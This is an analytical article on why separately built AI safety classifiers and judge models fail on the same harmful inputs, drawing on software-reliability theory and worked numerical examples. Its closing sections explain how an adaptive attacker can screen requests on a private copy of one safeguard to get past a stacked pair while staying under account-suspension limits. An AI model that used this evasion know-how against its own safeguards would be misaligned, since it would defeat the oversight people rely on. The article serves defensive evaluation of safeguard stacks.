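# How adversarially chosen inputs raise coincident failure among AI safeguards

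## Why do separately built safeguards fail on the same inputs?

Chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems usually run behind safeguards, components meant to stop harmful requests, outputs or actions. A safeguard may be a trained classifier, a judge model (a language model prompted to judge a text or proposed action) or a fixed set of filtering rules. Developers often install several, because one may catch harmful material that another misses. A second safeguard adds less protection the more often it fails on the same inputs as the first. Engineers studied this problem long before language models existed, mainly for software in aircraft and nuclear plants, and their theory applies to AI safeguards with little change.

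Suppose two classifiers sort requests into harmful and harmless, each trained on data labeled by a different team, and the teams never met. Each classifier lets through one harmful request in ten. The usual argument for running both is that the second stops nine-tenths of whatever gets past the first, so one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. This product of the separate failure rates is the independence prediction. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, finds the same reasoning behind the layered checks that developers place on the actions of AI agents. A rule filter that misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a judge model that misses 10.5% would together miss about 1.4% if their errors were independent. The predicted rate falls quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten safety techniques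 each fail with probability 0.1, so under independence all ten fail together with a probability of one in ten billion.

The multiplication holds only if a miss by one classifier carries no information about the other. Keeping the teams apart does not secure that.

### What counts as a miss

A miss is a harmful input that a safeguard lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless input that a safeguard blocks. A coincident failure occurs when two or more safeguards miss the same input, and the joint miss rate is how often this happens. A harmful action gets through the stack only if every safeguard misses it, while a single safeguard can block a harmless action. Yang therefore counts misses on 560 agent actions that should be blocked and false alarms on a separate set of 379 that should not. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, similarly counts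 only plant states that call for a shutdown when analyzing a nuclear protection system, because a missed shutdown may be a catastrophe and a needless one is comparatively benign.

The other factor is the usage profile, Q(x), the probability that each input x reaches the safeguards. Natural traffic is the stream of inputs that ordinary use produces, without anyone selecting inputs to defeat a safeguard. It includes some harmful requests from ordinary users. The term "benign traffic" can mean either ordinary traffic or harmless requests, so it is unclear here. A safeguard can only miss harmful requests, so a miss rate on natural traffic refers to the harmful part.

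Including harmless requests in the calculation makes independent classifiers appear to fail together too often. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and two classifiers each miss 10% of those independently, so that both miss 1% of them. As shares of all traffic, each classifier's misses are 0.001 and the joint misses are 0.0001. Multiplying the two individual shares predicts joint misses of only 0.000001, so the classifiers appear to fail together 100 times too often. This excess comes entirely from counting harmless requests in the denominator. In the formulas below, Q therefore covers only harmful inputs, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

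### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that Chen and Avizienis proposed it as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. As with the two classifiers, the hope was that people who work apart would make different mistakes.

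In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and they sent questions about the specification by email so that no one could let a hint slip in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Every program got a different set of tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a 28th program,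 which had already undergone several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases; the worst failed 9,656 times. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

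Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by checking the angle they form. More than one programmer remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. Because of this, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Four programmers treated comparing the cosines of angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs, and the shared faults in their preliminary analysis all occurred at both universities. They suggested, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same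 error. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce shared faults.

The programs in the experiment were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and were written by students. Knight and Leveson say that the result may or may not extend to other applications. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result invalidated reliability figures calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual programs, but it did not show that redundancy is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems that took a majority vote among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as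 the single programs.

### The Eckhardt–Lee model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already put the intuition about hard parts of a problem into mathematical form. It treats writing a program as a random draw. For safeguards, the classifier actually built is one draw from all the classifiers that a given development process could have produced, with other staff or other training data. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn classifier fails on input x, which for a harmful input means missing it. The hard region is the set of inputs where θ(x) is high.

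Start with a single classifier. Input x arrives with probability Q(x), and the classifier misses it with probability θ(x), so the expected miss rate is

E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

Now draw two classifiers separately and hold the input fixed. Because the draws are separate, the outcome for the first classifier on x carries no information about the outcome for the second:

P(both miss x) = θ(x) · θ(x) = θ(x)².

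This property is conditional independence, that is, independence once the input is given. In use, though, nobody knows the next input beforehand; it comes from Q. Averaging over Q gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step uses the definition of variance. The squared mean is the rate of joint misses expected under independence, and the variance of θ over the inputs is how far that rate falls short of the true one. Because variance is never negative, two classifiers from the same process miss together, on average, at least as often as expected under independence, no matter how strictly the teams were kept apart.

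A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Let nine-tenths of the harmful requests be easy and one-tenth hard.

| Harmful requests | Share, Q | Chance that one classifier misses, θ | Chance that both miss, θ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Average over Q | | 0.078 | 0.036 |

Each classifier misses 7.8% of harmful requests. Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.6%, and the actual figure is 3.6%, six times as high. Dividing the joint rate by the single rate gives the chance that the second classifier misses a request, given that the first one did:

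P(second misses | first misses) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

In this example, the second classifier has a 47% chance of missing a request that the first one missed, compared with 7.8% for a request we know nothing about. A miss by the first classifier is evidence that the request is hard, and hard requests are hard for the second classifier too. This happens even if the teams that built the classifiers never communicate.

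Eckhardt and Lee proved that the excess vanishes only if θ(x) is the same for every input that can occur, which they thought unlikely in most applications. Independence therefore depends on whether θ(x) varies across inputs, not on how low it is. If θ(x) were 0.6 for every input, two classifiers would both perform badly but fail independently. If θ(x) were zero for nearly all inputs and 0.1 for a few, both would perform very well, but their few failures would coincide far more often than they would by chance.

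One of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples has this second shape. No input defeats more than a tenth of the possible programs, about 99% of inputs defeat none, and a single program fails on average twice in ten thousand runs. Running five such programs under majority vote cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if failures were independent. It takes seventeen programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. The difficulty values are guesses, as Eckhardt and Lee say, because nobody had data to estimate them, but the direction of the independence formula's error does not depend on those guesses.

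Much of the early confusion came from using "independence" in several senses. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, separates three: teams can develop their versions independently, versions can fail independently on a given input, and versions can fail independently on an input that nobody knows in advance. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities requires the third. The Eckhardt–Lee model fully satisfies the first two but not the third.

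### Two processes with different blind spots

The Eckhardt–Lee result concerns two draws from one process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the two versions to come from different processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. At a fixed input the failures are again independent, so the chance that both miss x is θ_A(x) θ_B(x). Averaging over Q gives

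P(both miss) = Σ Q(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here a covariance replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose half of the harmful requests concern weapons and half concern fraud. Process A yields classifiers that miss 30% of the weapons requests and 2% of the fraud requests, and process B yields classifiers with those rates reversed. Every classifier then misses 16% of requests overall, so two classifiers would both miss 2.6% if their misses were independent. Two classifiers from process A both miss 4.5%, while one from each process both miss only 0.6%. If the two processes have identical difficulty functions, the covariance is a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt–Lee.

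This is the main theoretical argument for deliberately making development processes differ, and it has two weak points. First, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation for the Knight–Leveson programs and a negative one for an experiment with artificially seeded errors, which is described in the later review as rather contrived. Second, using a different process can lower quality. If process B produces much worse classifiers than process A, a classifier from each may jointly miss more inputs than two from A would, even if A and B tend to produce classifiers that miss quite different inputs.

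### From programs to classifiers

In this framework the "version" is the trained classifier. The process that produces it includes the labeling team, the written definition of harm, the sample of requests that the team labeled, the underlying language model, the training run and the threshold for blocking. Separately labeled safeguards, meaning safeguards trained on data whose harm labels came from different teams working without contact, differ in one of these parts, the labeling team. If the same company recruits both teams in the same way and gives them the same guidelines, the natural starting assumption is a single difficulty function, which is the Eckhardt–Lee case. If the teams differ systematically, for example in language or subject expertise, two difficulty functions are the better description, and we have to measure their covariance to know whether it is small.

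Sharing the other parts can make coincident failure more likely than the basic formula suggests. Salako notes that developers who never speak to each other may still have had the same education or used the same reference books, and that project managers send the same clarifications to every team. Two classifiers built on the same base model share an influence of this kind. Let Z stand for whatever the two share, and suppose their outcomes on x are independent given both x and Z. Then the chance that both miss x is the average of θ(x, Z)² over Z, which exceeds θ(x)² by the variance of θ(x, Z) over Z. Joint misses can therefore exceed the independence prediction both because inputs vary in difficulty and because the classifiers share a component. Joint miss counts do not distinguish these two effects. Writing about AI judges, Yang makes the related point that difficulty alone can make independently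 built components fail together, so the correlation that remains after adjusting for difficulty does not prove a shared mechanism.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that a program always fails or always succeeds on a given input. That assumption doesn't hold for a judge model that samples its answers, which may block a request today and pass the identical request tomorrow. Littlewood had already addressed this problem for hardware, where a pump may start on one occasion and fail to start on the next under the same conditions. He gives each component its own failure probability in each environment and averages over the components. The average is again a θ, and the derivation still holds, provided that the randomness in one safeguard is independent of the randomness in the other.

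### An average pair and a deployed pair

The results so far are averages over all the pairs the processes might have produced, but a company deploys only one pair. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs even when they come from a population with constant difficulty, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased.

Knight and Leveson's counts show how much coincident failure varied between pairs of programs in one experiment. Program 7 failed on 71 cases, and programs 12 and 14 each failed on all of them. Program 8 failed on 323 cases, and program 20 failed on all of those. Program 6 failed 1,149 times and program 22 failed 9,656 times, yet they failed together on only 15 cases, where multiplying their failure rates predicts 11. The independence prediction was therefore nearly right for programs 6 and 22, but pairing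 program 7 with program 12 would have given no protection on the inputs that defeated program 7. The theory gives good reason to distrust the prediction before any measurement, but it does not provide the joint failure rate for a particular pair.

For a known pair, Littlewood and colleagues write the joint rate directly. Let ω_A(x) be 1 if classifier A misses x and 0 if it does not, and define ω_B(x) in the same way for classifier B. With P_A and P_B as the separate miss rates,

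P_AB = Σ Q(x) ω_A(x) ω_B(x) = P_A P_B + Cov(ω_A, ω_B).

The random draw of classifiers has dropped out, and the only uncertainty left is which input comes next.

Both models also hold Q fixed. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Their derivation averages over classifiers at each input and then over inputs, which works because the weights Q(x) are the same whichever classifiers are drawn. If the inputs depend on the classifiers, as they do when an attacker reacts to the safeguards, the weights change with the misses and θ(x)² is no longer the right quantity to average.

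### Why the correlation is not a property of the safeguards

Q appears in the mean difficulty, in the variance, in the covariance of two processes and in the joint rate of a known pair. It therefore also appears in any correlation that someone calculates from these quantities. The usual measure is φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no failure records, which is 0 for no association and 1 for identical records:

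φ = (P_AB − P_A P_B) / √[P_A (1 − P_A) P_B (1 − P_B)].

In this example, two classifiers, A and B, are never retrained. Some harmful requests get past only A, some past only B, some past both, and the rest past neither. The table gives three invented usage profiles for this pair.

| Requests that only A misses | Requests that only B misses | Requests that both miss | Miss rate of A and of B | φ |
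|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% each | −0.05 |
| 4% | 4% | 1% | 5% each | 0.16 |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 5% each | 0.79 |

The three rows differ only in the mix of requests. Each classifier tested alone would have a 5% miss rate in every row, so independence predicts a joint miss rate of 0.25%. The actual joint rate is zero in the first row and sixteen times the prediction in the last. A measured φ therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it as well as on the two safeguards. Someone who can shift those inputs toward requests that both classifiers miss can raise the joint miss rate without changing either classifier.

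## How much does coincident failure rise when inputs come from the hard region?

Developers employ red teamers to look for inputs that defeat a system before attackers find them. Both groups shift the usage profile toward the hard region. Ordinary use can shift it too, because the profile may vary from one user environment to another (Popov and Littlewood, 2004, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*). How much the joint miss rate rises depends on how hard the hard inputs are and how rare they were before the shift.

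Suppose that 99% of the harmful requests in natural traffic are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Two safeguards come from the same development process, so these values apply to both. The expected miss rate of each safeguard is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149,

or 1.49%, and the joint miss rate is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0026,

or 0.26%. Independence predicts 0.0149², about 0.022%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 12.

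A hard request is 50 times as likely as an easy one to get past one safeguard, and 50 × 50 = 2,500 times as likely to get past both. As a result, the hard 1% of requests causes 34% of each safeguard's misses but 96% of the joint misses.

If a red team sends a mix in which 80% of the requests are hard, the single miss rate rises to 40%, 27 times the natural rate, and the joint miss rate rises to 20%, 77 times the natural rate. Hard requests are now 80 times as common, so the misses they cause are also 80 times as common. Easy requests add almost nothing to either new rate, so each multiple is roughly 80 times the share of misses that hard requests caused under the natural mix. That share was 34% for single misses and 96% for joint misses, which gives 0.34 × 80 ≈ 27 and 0.96 × 80 ≈ 77.

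If the red team sends only hard requests, each safeguard misses half of them, and a quarter get past both. In natural traffic, about one harmful request in 385 gets past both, so the joint miss rate rises 96-fold, while each safeguard's own miss rate rises 34-fold. The joint rise is close to the maximum of 100-fold, which applies to both rates because no request becomes more than 100 times as frequent as in natural traffic.

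A third safeguard from the same process would only cut the joint failure rate by about half, from 0.26% to 0.125% in natural traffic and from 25% to 12.5% on hard requests. The reduction is similar in both cases because nearly all the requests that get past two safeguards in natural traffic are hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated a comparable shift for programs that take a majority vote. In their mildest case, one input in 100,000 defeats 5% of the possible programs and the other inputs defeat none. In their most severe case, seven inputs in 100,000 defeat some of the programs, and the worst defeats 15%. The average failure rate of a single program rises 11-fold between the two cases, from 5 in ten million to 55 in ten million. To keep the failure rate of the whole system below one in a billion, a designer needs nine programs in the mild case and twenty-one in the severe one. By the same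 figures, the probability that two given programs fail together rises 21-fold. The calculation depends only on how often inputs of each difficulty arrive, so the result is the same whether the programs got worse or the mix of inputs got harder.

### Why the measures disagree

People measure coincident failure by the joint miss rate, by the ratio of that rate to the one predicted under independence, or by the correlation φ. The table shows all three as the share of hard requests grows. The φ values are for an average pair, calculated by putting the expected single and joint miss rates into the formula.

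| Share of hard requests | One safeguard misses | Both miss | Independence predicts | Ratio of joint rate to prediction | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (natural) | 1.49% | 0.26% | 0.022% | 11.7 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.35% | 7.2 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 40.2% | 20.0% | 16.2% | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0 |

The joint miss rate rises with each row of the table, as the share of hard requests grows. The ratio rises slightly from 11.7 to 13 when about 2% of the requests are hard, then falls to 1. φ climbs to a peak of about 0.40 when roughly one request in six is hard, then drops to zero. φ is 0.16 both in natural traffic and when 80% of the requests are hard, although the joint miss rate is 77 times higher in the second case.

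The ratio behaves this way because it measures how uneven the difficulty is. Dividing the joint rate E[θ²] by the independence prediction (E[θ])² gives

1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])²,

so what matters is the spread of difficulty relative to its average. Natural traffic has a low average and a few requests far above it, which makes the relative spread large. When all requests are equally hard, there is no spread left, so the ratio is 1 however high the miss rates are.

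The ratio also has a maximum, which falls as the safeguards miss more requests. The number of requests that both safeguards miss cannot exceed the number that one of them misses, so the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the single miss rate. Two identical classifiers, which miss exactly the same requests, would reach this maximum, with a ratio of 67 at the natural miss rate of 1.49% but only 2.5 at the harder mix's rate of 40%.

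An example that Littlewood and colleagues use to explain the basic model shows the same effect. An imaginary program faces five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. The other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the rate predicted by independence. If we remove the input that never causes a failure, these probabilities become 0.58 and 0.37. Both have risen exactly 100-fold, but the independence prediction is the square of the single-program probability, so it has risen 10,000-fold. The ratio of joint failures to the prediction therefore drops from 110 to 1.1.

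A low correlation on red-team data can therefore accompany a very high joint miss rate, so it is not evidence that the safeguards complement each other well. The chance that one safeguard misses a request, given that the other has missed it, is less misleading in this example because it keeps rising with the share of hard requests. It is 17% in natural traffic, 43% when a tenth of the requests are hard, and 50% when all of them are. It is also useful in practice, because it shows how much of what gets past one safeguard the other will stop.

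### Safeguards with different weak spots

So far both safeguards have had the same difficulty function. Suppose instead that they come from two processes, A and B, whose hard regions overlap only slightly.

| Harmful requests | Natural share | θ for process A | θ for process B | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 98% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Hard for A only | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
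| Hard for B only | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hard for both | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In natural traffic, each safeguard misses 1.55% of requests, and 0.078% get past both. Two safeguards from process A would jointly miss 0.29%, so using two processes cuts the joint rate to just over a quarter of that. The correlation between the two safeguards' failures (φ) is only 0.035. Based on these figures, a developer would have good reason to be pleased with the pair.

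An attacker who sends only requests that are hard for both safeguards gets 25% of them through, 321 times the natural rate. Two safeguards from process A would also let 25% through, so using two processes gives no benefit against this attacker. In natural traffic, the benefit comes from requests hard for one safeguard and easy for the other, and the attacker sends none of those.

Other hard mixes give quite different results with the same two safeguards.

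| Requests sent | A misses | B misses | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 1.55% | 1.55% | 0.078% | 0.035 |
| Half hard for A only, half hard for B only | 26% | 26% | 1% | −0.30 |
| All requests hard for A, in natural proportions | 50% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Only requests hard for both | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

When each request is hard for exactly one safeguard, the correlation is clearly negative and the joint failure rate is far below the 6.8% predicted under independence, but still 13 times the natural joint rate. When a red team concentrates on everything that is hard for A, the joint rate rises 69-fold. The two safeguards then fail exactly independently, even though difficulty varies a great deal for B, because θ for process A is 0.5 on all of these requests. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and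 colleagues, 2004) gives the general rule that two channels fail independently if difficulty does not vary for one of them, however it varies for the other, and applies it to the two channels of a nuclear protection system.

The joint rate under attack depends little on the natural size of the overlap. If the overlap shrinks from 0.2% of requests to 0.02%, and the requests that leave it become easy, the natural joint rate falls from 0.078% to 0.033%, but an attacker who sends only requests from the overlap still gets 25% of them through. A smaller overlap may take longer to find, and the calculation leaves out that extra effort.

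### The worst mix of inputs

Real requests do not fall into two or four classes, and nobody knows the whole difficulty function of a safeguard. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) calculates how high the joint failure rate can be when only the extremes of that function are known. Let θ(hi) be the difficulty of the hardest input and θ(lo) that of the easiest, and let P₁ be the miss rate of a single safeguard and P₂ the joint miss rate of two safeguards produced by the same process.

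A short argument gives their main bound. For every input x, neither θ(hi) − θ(x) nor θ(x) − θ(lo) is negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

θ(x)² ≤ [θ(hi) + θ(lo)] θ(x) − θ(hi) θ(lo),

and averaging both sides over the usage profile gives

P₂ ≤ [θ(hi) + θ(lo)] P₁ − θ(hi) θ(lo).

The two sides are equal only if every input that occurs has either the highest or the lowest difficulty. For a given single miss rate, then, the worst profile is a mixture of the very hardest and the very easiest inputs, with nothing in between. Bishop and Strigini start from this profile. They put weight z on the hardest input and 1 − z on the easiest, so that

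P₁ = z θ(hi) + (1 − z) θ(lo) and P₂ = z θ(hi)² + (1 − z) θ(lo)².

(Their text at one point calls z the probability of the easiest input, but their equations work only if it is the probability of the hardest.)

Someone who knows less has to settle for a weaker bound. If θ(lo) is unknown, the cautious assumption is that it is zero, which leaves

P₂ ≤ θ(hi) P₁.

P₁ is an average of difficulties, so it cannot exceed the highest one, θ(hi), and P₂ is therefore at most θ(hi)² under any profile. If θ(hi) is also unknown, it could be 1. The only bound left is then P₂ ≤ P₁, which allows for the possibility that the second safeguard adds nothing.

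A different bound applies when we know only how uneven the difficulty is, as expressed by the ratio k = θ(hi)/θ(lo). With the two-point profile, the joint rate divided by the independence prediction is

P₂ / P₁² = [(k² − 1) z + 1] / [(k − 1) z + 1]².

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero shows that this is largest at z = 1/(k + 1). Putting that value back in gives

P₂ ≤ [(k + 1)² / 4k] P₁².

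In the two-class example, k is 50. The ratio is largest, at 13.0, when the weight on hard requests is 1/51, or about 2%. This is the small peak just after the natural profile. The natural mix, with 1% hard requests, was already close to the mix that makes the independence prediction look worst.

The worst case given by this bound is attainable only when P₁, the single miss rate, is at most 2/(k + 1). Above that limit, the profile that reaches the bound would need a hardest input with a difficulty above 1, which is impossible, so for those rates Bishop and Strigini set θ(hi) to 1 and θ(lo) to 1/k in the main bound. For k = 50, the limit is 3.9%. The natural rate of 1.49% is below it, but the red-team mix's rate of 40% is above it, and at that rate the unmodified formula would allow a joint miss rate of 210%.

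| What someone knows besides the single miss rate | Highest possible joint rate, natural mix | Highest possible joint rate, 80% hard |
|---|---|---|
| θ(hi) = 0.5 and θ(lo) = 0.01 | 0.26% | 20.0% |
| Only θ(hi) = 0.5 | 0.75% | 20.1% |
| Only k = 50 | 0.29% | 39% |
| Nothing else | 1.49% | 40% |

Knowing k is nearly as good as knowing both extremes on the natural mix, but almost useless on the red-team mix. The opposite is true of knowing θ(hi). Every entry in the table also depends on the single miss rate for its mix, which an attack changes. Only the limit θ(hi)² needs neither a miss rate nor a profile, so it is the most relevant of these bounds to an attack. Here it is 25%, and an attacker can reach it by sending only hard requests.

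Bishop and Strigini note the odd consequence that, in the formula with k, the worst case is good only if the easiest inputs are "bad enough". Suppose a developer retrains both safeguards and cuts θ on easy requests from 0.01 to 0.001 but leaves it unchanged on hard ones. In natural traffic, the single miss rate falls from 1.49% to 0.60%. The joint rate falls only from 0.26% to 0.25%, which is now 70 times the independence prediction. On hard requests alone, the joint rate remains 25%. Popov and Littlewood found the same possibility in their model of software testing, where removing faults can make inputs less difficult overall but make their difficulty vary more.

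The bounds depend on assumptions that an attack may break. Like the basic model, they describe the average pair of safeguards and require the two to fail independently on any given input. Bishop and Strigini warn that a flaw in a shared specification would violate the independence assumption. For classifiers, a flaw in a shared definition of harm would do the same. The bounds also assume that the attacker chooses the mix of inputs without regard to which safeguards the process produced.

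Bishop and colleagues have a related bound for safeguards from two different processes. It holds the profile fixed and treats one of the difficulty functions as unknown. The motivating case was a reactor protection system with software in only one of its channels. Engineers had estimated how often the other channel's hardware would fail on each of fewer than twenty types of demand, but they had only an overall failure rate for the software. In the worst case, as many of the software's failures as possible fall on the type of demand where the hardware is most likely to fail, any remaining failures fall on the next most likely type, and so on. If all the software's failures fit into the first type, the rate at which the software and that hardware fail together is at most the software's overall failure rate multiplied by the hardware's highest failure probability.

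In the four-class example, a developer can use this procedure knowing B's difficulty in each class but only A's overall miss rate, 1.55%. Requests that are hard for B make up 1.1% of natural traffic. In the worst case, A misses all of them, and its remaining misses fall where B's difficulty is 0.02. The joint rate is then 0.56%, about seven times the true 0.078%. This bound is fairly loose, but it is well below the 1.55% the developer would have to assume without knowing where B is weak.

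### Difficulty functions measured on real programs

The difficulty values in these examples are invented. Measuring θ(x) requires many versions built for the same purpose, so that we can count how many fail on each input. Such collections are rare outside programming exercises. The richest comes from the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid, where anyone can submit solutions to set programming problems and have them checked automatically.

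Bishop and Strigini take θ(hi) = 0.2282 and θ(lo) = 0.1012 from about 3,000 first attempts at a relatively simple mathematical problem, so k is about 2.25. No mix of inputs could raise the joint failure rate of an average pair more than about 17% above the independence prediction, and the formula applies up to a single failure rate of 62%. The joint rate could range from 1.0% to 5.2%, depending on the mix. In general, moving from the easiest inputs to the hardest multiplies the single rate by k and the joint rate by k². Someone choosing the worst inputs could therefore raise the joint rate at most about fivefold here, compared with 2,500-fold between all-easy and all-hard requests in the two-class example.

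A good safeguard may well have a larger k than this, because one in ten of these programs failed on even the easiest input. *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2005) compared three problems from the same website to see what happens as the programs improve. Van der Meulen and Revilla ran the first attempts at each problem on a few thousand inputs, then removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated the failure rates for pairs of the remaining programs. Pairs failed almost independently while the average failure rate was above roughly 3%, but departed further and further from independence as it fell below 1%. A pair ended up ten to a hundred times as reliable as a single program, and making the individual programs still more reliable mostly did not widen that advantage.

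Removing the worst programs had a similar effect on the ratio to switching from the red-team mix back to natural traffic in the first table. Failures became rare, and the remaining ones were concentrated on fewer inputs. This suggests that near-independence among weak prototype safeguards is no evidence of near-independence among the polished versions a company deploys.

One exception was a problem about factorials, where the last faulty Pascal programs failed on different inputs from the last faulty C and C++ programs, so a mixed pair almost never failed. Van der Meulen and Revilla advise caution because few Pascal programs remained by then, and the way they removed programs from the collection may have produced the effect. They also weighted every test input equally, so their results describe a single usage profile that resembles neither natural traffic nor an attack.

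*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen's doctoral thesis (2008), drew on more than 2.5 million submitted programs and plotted difficulty functions for two of the problems. One problem was about the length of a number sequence. Of the 13,575 people who submitted programs for it, 8,069 got it wrong at the first attempt. Their wrong programs gave about a thousand different sets of outputs, but only a few of these were frequent, and a few common mistakes largely determined which inputs were hard. If classifiers behave similarly, one widespread gap in how labelers understand harm could account for much of a hard region.

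The inputs on which a program failed were often not adjacent. Van der Meulen concludes that failures probably do not form the connected areas that some test strategies assume. For the number-sequence problem, the difficulty function also changed shape as programmers corrected their programs. A red team that has mapped the hard region of one generation of safeguards may therefore have to map it again after retraining. However, small programs for mathematical puzzles are only weak evidence about classifiers that process human language.

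## What changes when the attacker adapts to the safeguards?

In every example so far, someone chose the mix of inputs without knowing which safeguards would receive it. An adaptive attacker changes the inputs in response to the safeguards' behavior, and the damage depends on how much of that behavior the attacker can observe.

People who send ordinary harmful requests produce natural traffic. A red teamer may instead pick kinds of request that safeguards in general tend to get wrong, which gives a harder mix. Either mix would stay the same if the company swapped its safeguards for another pair from the same development process, so Q is fixed and the earlier formulas apply. The formulas no longer apply when an attacker tries inputs on safeguard A and sends B only those that A let through, because the inputs that reach B then depend on A's mistakes. An attacker with still better access can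 test inputs against the assembled stack (all the safeguards running together as deployed), which makes the mix depend on the exact pair in use.

### Inputs that have already beaten one safeguard

An attacker may be able to run A privately, for example if A is a publicly available classifier. Suppose the attacker starts with natural harmful requests and keeps those that A misses. Request x turns up with probability Q(x) and gets past A with probability θ(x). Taken over all the classifiers that could have been A, its share of the kept requests is

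Q′(x) = Q(x) θ(x) / E[θ],

where dividing by A's expected miss rate makes the shares add up to one. If B comes from the same process, it misses x with probability θ(x), so its miss rate on the kept requests is

Σ Q′(x) θ(x) = E[θ²] / E[θ].

If an attacker keeps only the requests that beat safeguard A, safeguard B misses 17% of them in the two-class example, compared with 1.5% of unselected requests. The attacker doesn't need to know what makes a request hard, because screening on A favors hard ones. If the attacker then keeps only the requests that also beat B, nearly all of them are hard, and a third safeguard from the same process misses 48% of them. In general, a safeguard misses E[θ^(m+1)] / E[θ^m] of the requests that have beaten m others, where θ is a request's difficulty, the chance that a safeguard misses it. This fraction never falls as m grows, and it approaches the difficulty of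 the hardest requests, here 50%.

An attacker who screens requests on a private copy of A has to try just as many in total, but sends far fewer to the stack. On average, A misses one in 67 natural requests, and both safeguards miss one in 385. To find one that both miss, an attacker who sends everything to the stack therefore exposes B to an average of 385 requests, compared with about six for an attacker who screens. A company that suspends accounts after twenty blocked requests would usually stop the attacker who sends everything, but rarely the one who screens.

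Safeguards from different processes do better against an attacker who adapts. In the four-class example, where the hard regions of processes A and B overlap only slightly, a safeguard from process B misses 5% of the requests that have beaten one from process A, while a second safeguard from process A would miss 18%. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, go further and recommend "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. A developer could try this with classifiers by training the one from process B on harmful requests that the one from process A misses.

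The benefit shrinks once the attacker has a collection of requests that beat both safeguards. In the four-class example, 64% of such a collection comes from the overlap, which makes up only 0.2% of natural traffic. If the company replaces both safeguards with a new pair produced by the same two processes, 16% of the collection still gets past both. That is about 210 times the natural joint miss rate, even though the attacker has never tested anything on the new safeguards.

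### Testing against the assembled stack

For a known pair, the joint miss rate is Σ Q(x) ω_A(x) ω_B(x), where the product of the two ω terms is 1 only if both safeguards miss x. An attacker who can test the assembled stack can choose Q after finding inputs where the product is 1. If the attacker can send even one such input repeatedly, they can raise the joint miss rate on their own traffic to 100%, however small the rate was on natural traffic.

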